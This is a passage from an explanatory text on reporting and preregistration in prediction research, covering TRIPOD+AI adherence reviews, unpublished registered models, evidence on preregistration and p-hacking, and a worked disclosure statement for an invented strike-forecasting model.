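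Other reviews give higher scores. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* reports average adherence of 60 per cent to the 2024 list across 28 studies of cancer patients. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care, rated reporting as good in 41, though only three reported testing a model on patients as they arrived. Some of the difference probably comes from scoring. Partheniadis and colleagues credited an item only if a paper reported every part of it, and a more lenient reviewer could give the same paper a much higher score. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a common scoring system, which should make later scores easier to compare.

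Enforcing a checklist may matter more than how it is worded. Only four of the 53 covid-19 studies appeared in journals that recommended TRIPOD to authors, and only seven came with a completed checklist. Singh cites research on other reporting guidelines, including a before-and-after study at a surgical journal, as evidence that requiring checklists works better than only publishing the guidelines.

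### Prediction models that never appear

Reporting checklists apply only to written papers. In *Planned but ever published*, White, Parsons and colleagues (2024) searched ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry of medical studies, to find out how many planned prediction models go unreported. They found 928 observational studies, registered between 2000 and March 2022, that planned to build or test a prediction model, and could match only 137 to a published paper.

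The raw publication rate of 15 per cent is too pessimistic, because about half of the studies had registered since 2020 and many were still recruiting patients. Allowing for the time since each study began, White and colleagues estimated that 3 per cent had published within two years, 12 per cent within five and 28 per cent within ten. They may have missed papers that didn't mention the registration number. They don't know why the rest went unpublished, but some teams may have run out of patients or money, and others may have found that their model didn't work.

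If poor results were the main reason models went unpublished, the published scores would be too high even if every paper were complete. Suppose ten teams build equally good models with a true AUC of 0.75, each measured with a standard error of 0.03, and only the teams with the three highest measured AUCs publish. Their average published AUC will be about 0.78. Readers can at least see from the registry that ten teams built models.

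The great majority of studies in this field are never registered, so a registry can't provide this information for them. Registration also doesn't always come before the results. White and colleagues found that 74 of the 928 studies, or 8 per cent, were already complete when the researchers registered them.

### What preregistration fixes in advance

Researchers can register a study without saying how they will analyse it, but in psychology, preregistration usually means filing a more detailed plan. On AsPredicted, a website that Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn launched in December 2015, authors answer eight questions and receive a dated one-page document. They state their main question, outcome measures, conditions, exact analyses, rules for excluding observations and sample size, and whether they have already collected any data. They can also add anything else they want to fix in advance.

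Simmons and colleagues (2018) describe preregistration as a form of disclosure with two advantages over the 21-word disclosure statement: other people can check it, and it protects honest researchers who make unusual choices. If a critic doubts that anyone would have planned to adjust for the father's age, the researcher can show the plan. She doesn't have to predict the result, and she can run other analyses if she labels them exploratory. By the time Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn published *Pre-registration* in 2021, the practice was spreading fast.

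But they go too far in writing that preregistration makes researchers "immune to suspicions of p-hacking". A plan helps only if it is specific enough to rule out alternatives and if someone compares it with the paper. AsPredicted also keeps plans private until the author releases them, to stop rivals from taking the idea. A researcher could therefore file 20 plans for 20 studies and release only the plan for the study that worked, much like the publisher of the stock-tip letters. A public registry prevents this, as long as readers look for the other entries.

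Registered reports settle more in advance than the other practices, because the journal has also agreed beforehand to publish.

| Practice | What the author settles before the results | Selection that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement | Nothing | Whole studies and, under the 21 words, analyses |
| Registry entry without an analysis plan | That the study exists, and its main aim | Analyses, and whether to publish |
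| Detailed preregistration | Measures, sample size, exclusions and analyses | Whether to publish, and whether to reveal a private plan |
| Registered report | All of these, and publication | Withdrawing the paper before it appears |

Preregistration is less useful to researchers who work with old data, as most people who run backtests do, because they may already know roughly what happened. For existing data, Simmons and colleagues recommend full disclosure and evidence that the result holds under many equally reasonable analyses.

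### Whether preregistration reduces selection

Registered reports supported their first hypothesis less than half as often as ordinary psychology papers did, though their hypotheses may have been less likely to be true to begin with. Studies of ordinary preregistration have found much smaller differences, or none.

Abel Brodeur and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. Selective analysis tends to leave a surplus of results just past the threshold for significance, like the surplus of AUC values just above 0.8. Brodeur and colleagues found no meaningful difference between preregistered trials and the rest, but trials with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less evidence of p-hacking.

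*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker et al., 2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that weren't preregistered. The preregistered studies didn't report fewer positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors, but they had larger samples and more often included a calculation of how many participants they needed.

Neither project randomly assigned researchers to preregister. People who volunteer for it are probably more careful than average, which should make preregistered studies look better, so the lack of a difference is disappointing. In the psychology project, though, the preregistered studies could have contained fewer false findings and still reported as many positive ones, because larger samples detect more of the effects that exist. All 193 had also earned a prize or badge, so they didn't include studies that researchers planned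 and then abandoned.

The results fit together reasonably well if the effect of registration depends on what the plan contains. A bare registry entry leaves the analysis open, and in economics it made no visible difference. A complete plan fixes most of the analysis choices and was associated with less p-hacking. A registered report also settles publication before the results are known, and it showed the largest difference, though in another field and on another measure. A forecaster who announces that she will test her model next year therefore does little for her readers unless she also says which forecasts will count and how she will score them.

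### A model statement for a forecasting study

A forecaster can combine the useful parts of these practices in a five-item statement. The example below is for an invented study of a model that forecasts whether a strike will end within four weeks. The researchers advertise the model as "80 per cent accurate" because it was right on 128 of the 160 strikes they report.

| Item | What the authors write |
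|---|---|
| Full record | The model made 212 forecasts between January 2023 and December 2025. We posted each one on a public page the day we made it. These are the only forecasts it made in that period. |
| Selection rule | We report the 160 strikes that involved at least 50 workers, had an undisputed end date and had wage figures that the employer did not later correct. |
| Who applied it, and when | An assistant checked the number of workers before each forecast. We applied the other two criteria ourselves in January 2026, when we knew the results. |
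| Exclusions, with outcomes | Fewer than 50 workers: 30 strikes, 18 forecasts right. Corrected wage figures: 12 strikes, 5 right. Disputed end date: 10 strikes, no agreed result. |
| Versions tried | Nine, all compared on strikes from 2018 to 2022. We chose one in December 2022 and have not changed it since. |

The statement takes about 150 words and helps readers judge where the claim applies. The limit of 50 workers is not a problem for readers interested in large strikes, because the assistant applied it before each forecast. The claim does not extend to small strikes, since the model was right on only 60 per cent of them.

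The 12 strikes with corrected wage figures should be included in the record, even though the model had the wrong information when it forecast them. Someone who uses the model next year will also have wage figures that employers later correct, and won't know which ones. The model was right on only five of the 12, so including them lowers the accuracy rate from 80 to 77 per cent. If the ten disputed strikes were also large, the rate for all 182 large strikes is between 73 and 79 per cent, depending on how the disputes are resolved.

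The dates in the last item matter as much as the number of versions. The authors chose one version before the first of the 212 forecasts, so the other eight can't have inflated the result. If they had compared all nine on the 160 reported strikes and kept the best, the 80 per cent score would be much weaker evidence of reliability. With nine independent versions, each truly right 75 per cent of the time, the best would be expected to score about 80 per cent by luck.

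The statement covers only how the sample was selected, so the authors should also give the base rate. If 104 of the 160 strikes ended within four weeks, someone who always predicted this would have been right 65 per cent of the time.

An advertisement has no room for a table, but it can say, "We were right on 128 of 160 strikes. We left out 52 other forecasts, of which 23 were right, 19 were wrong and 10 are undecided." Anyone can check the total against the public page. Readers must still trust the authors about the number of versions, unless the authors filed a dated note when they made their choice. Authors who never kept a public list can't offer the same assurance, but they can follow the TRIPOD+AI rule on protocols and say that no such list exists.
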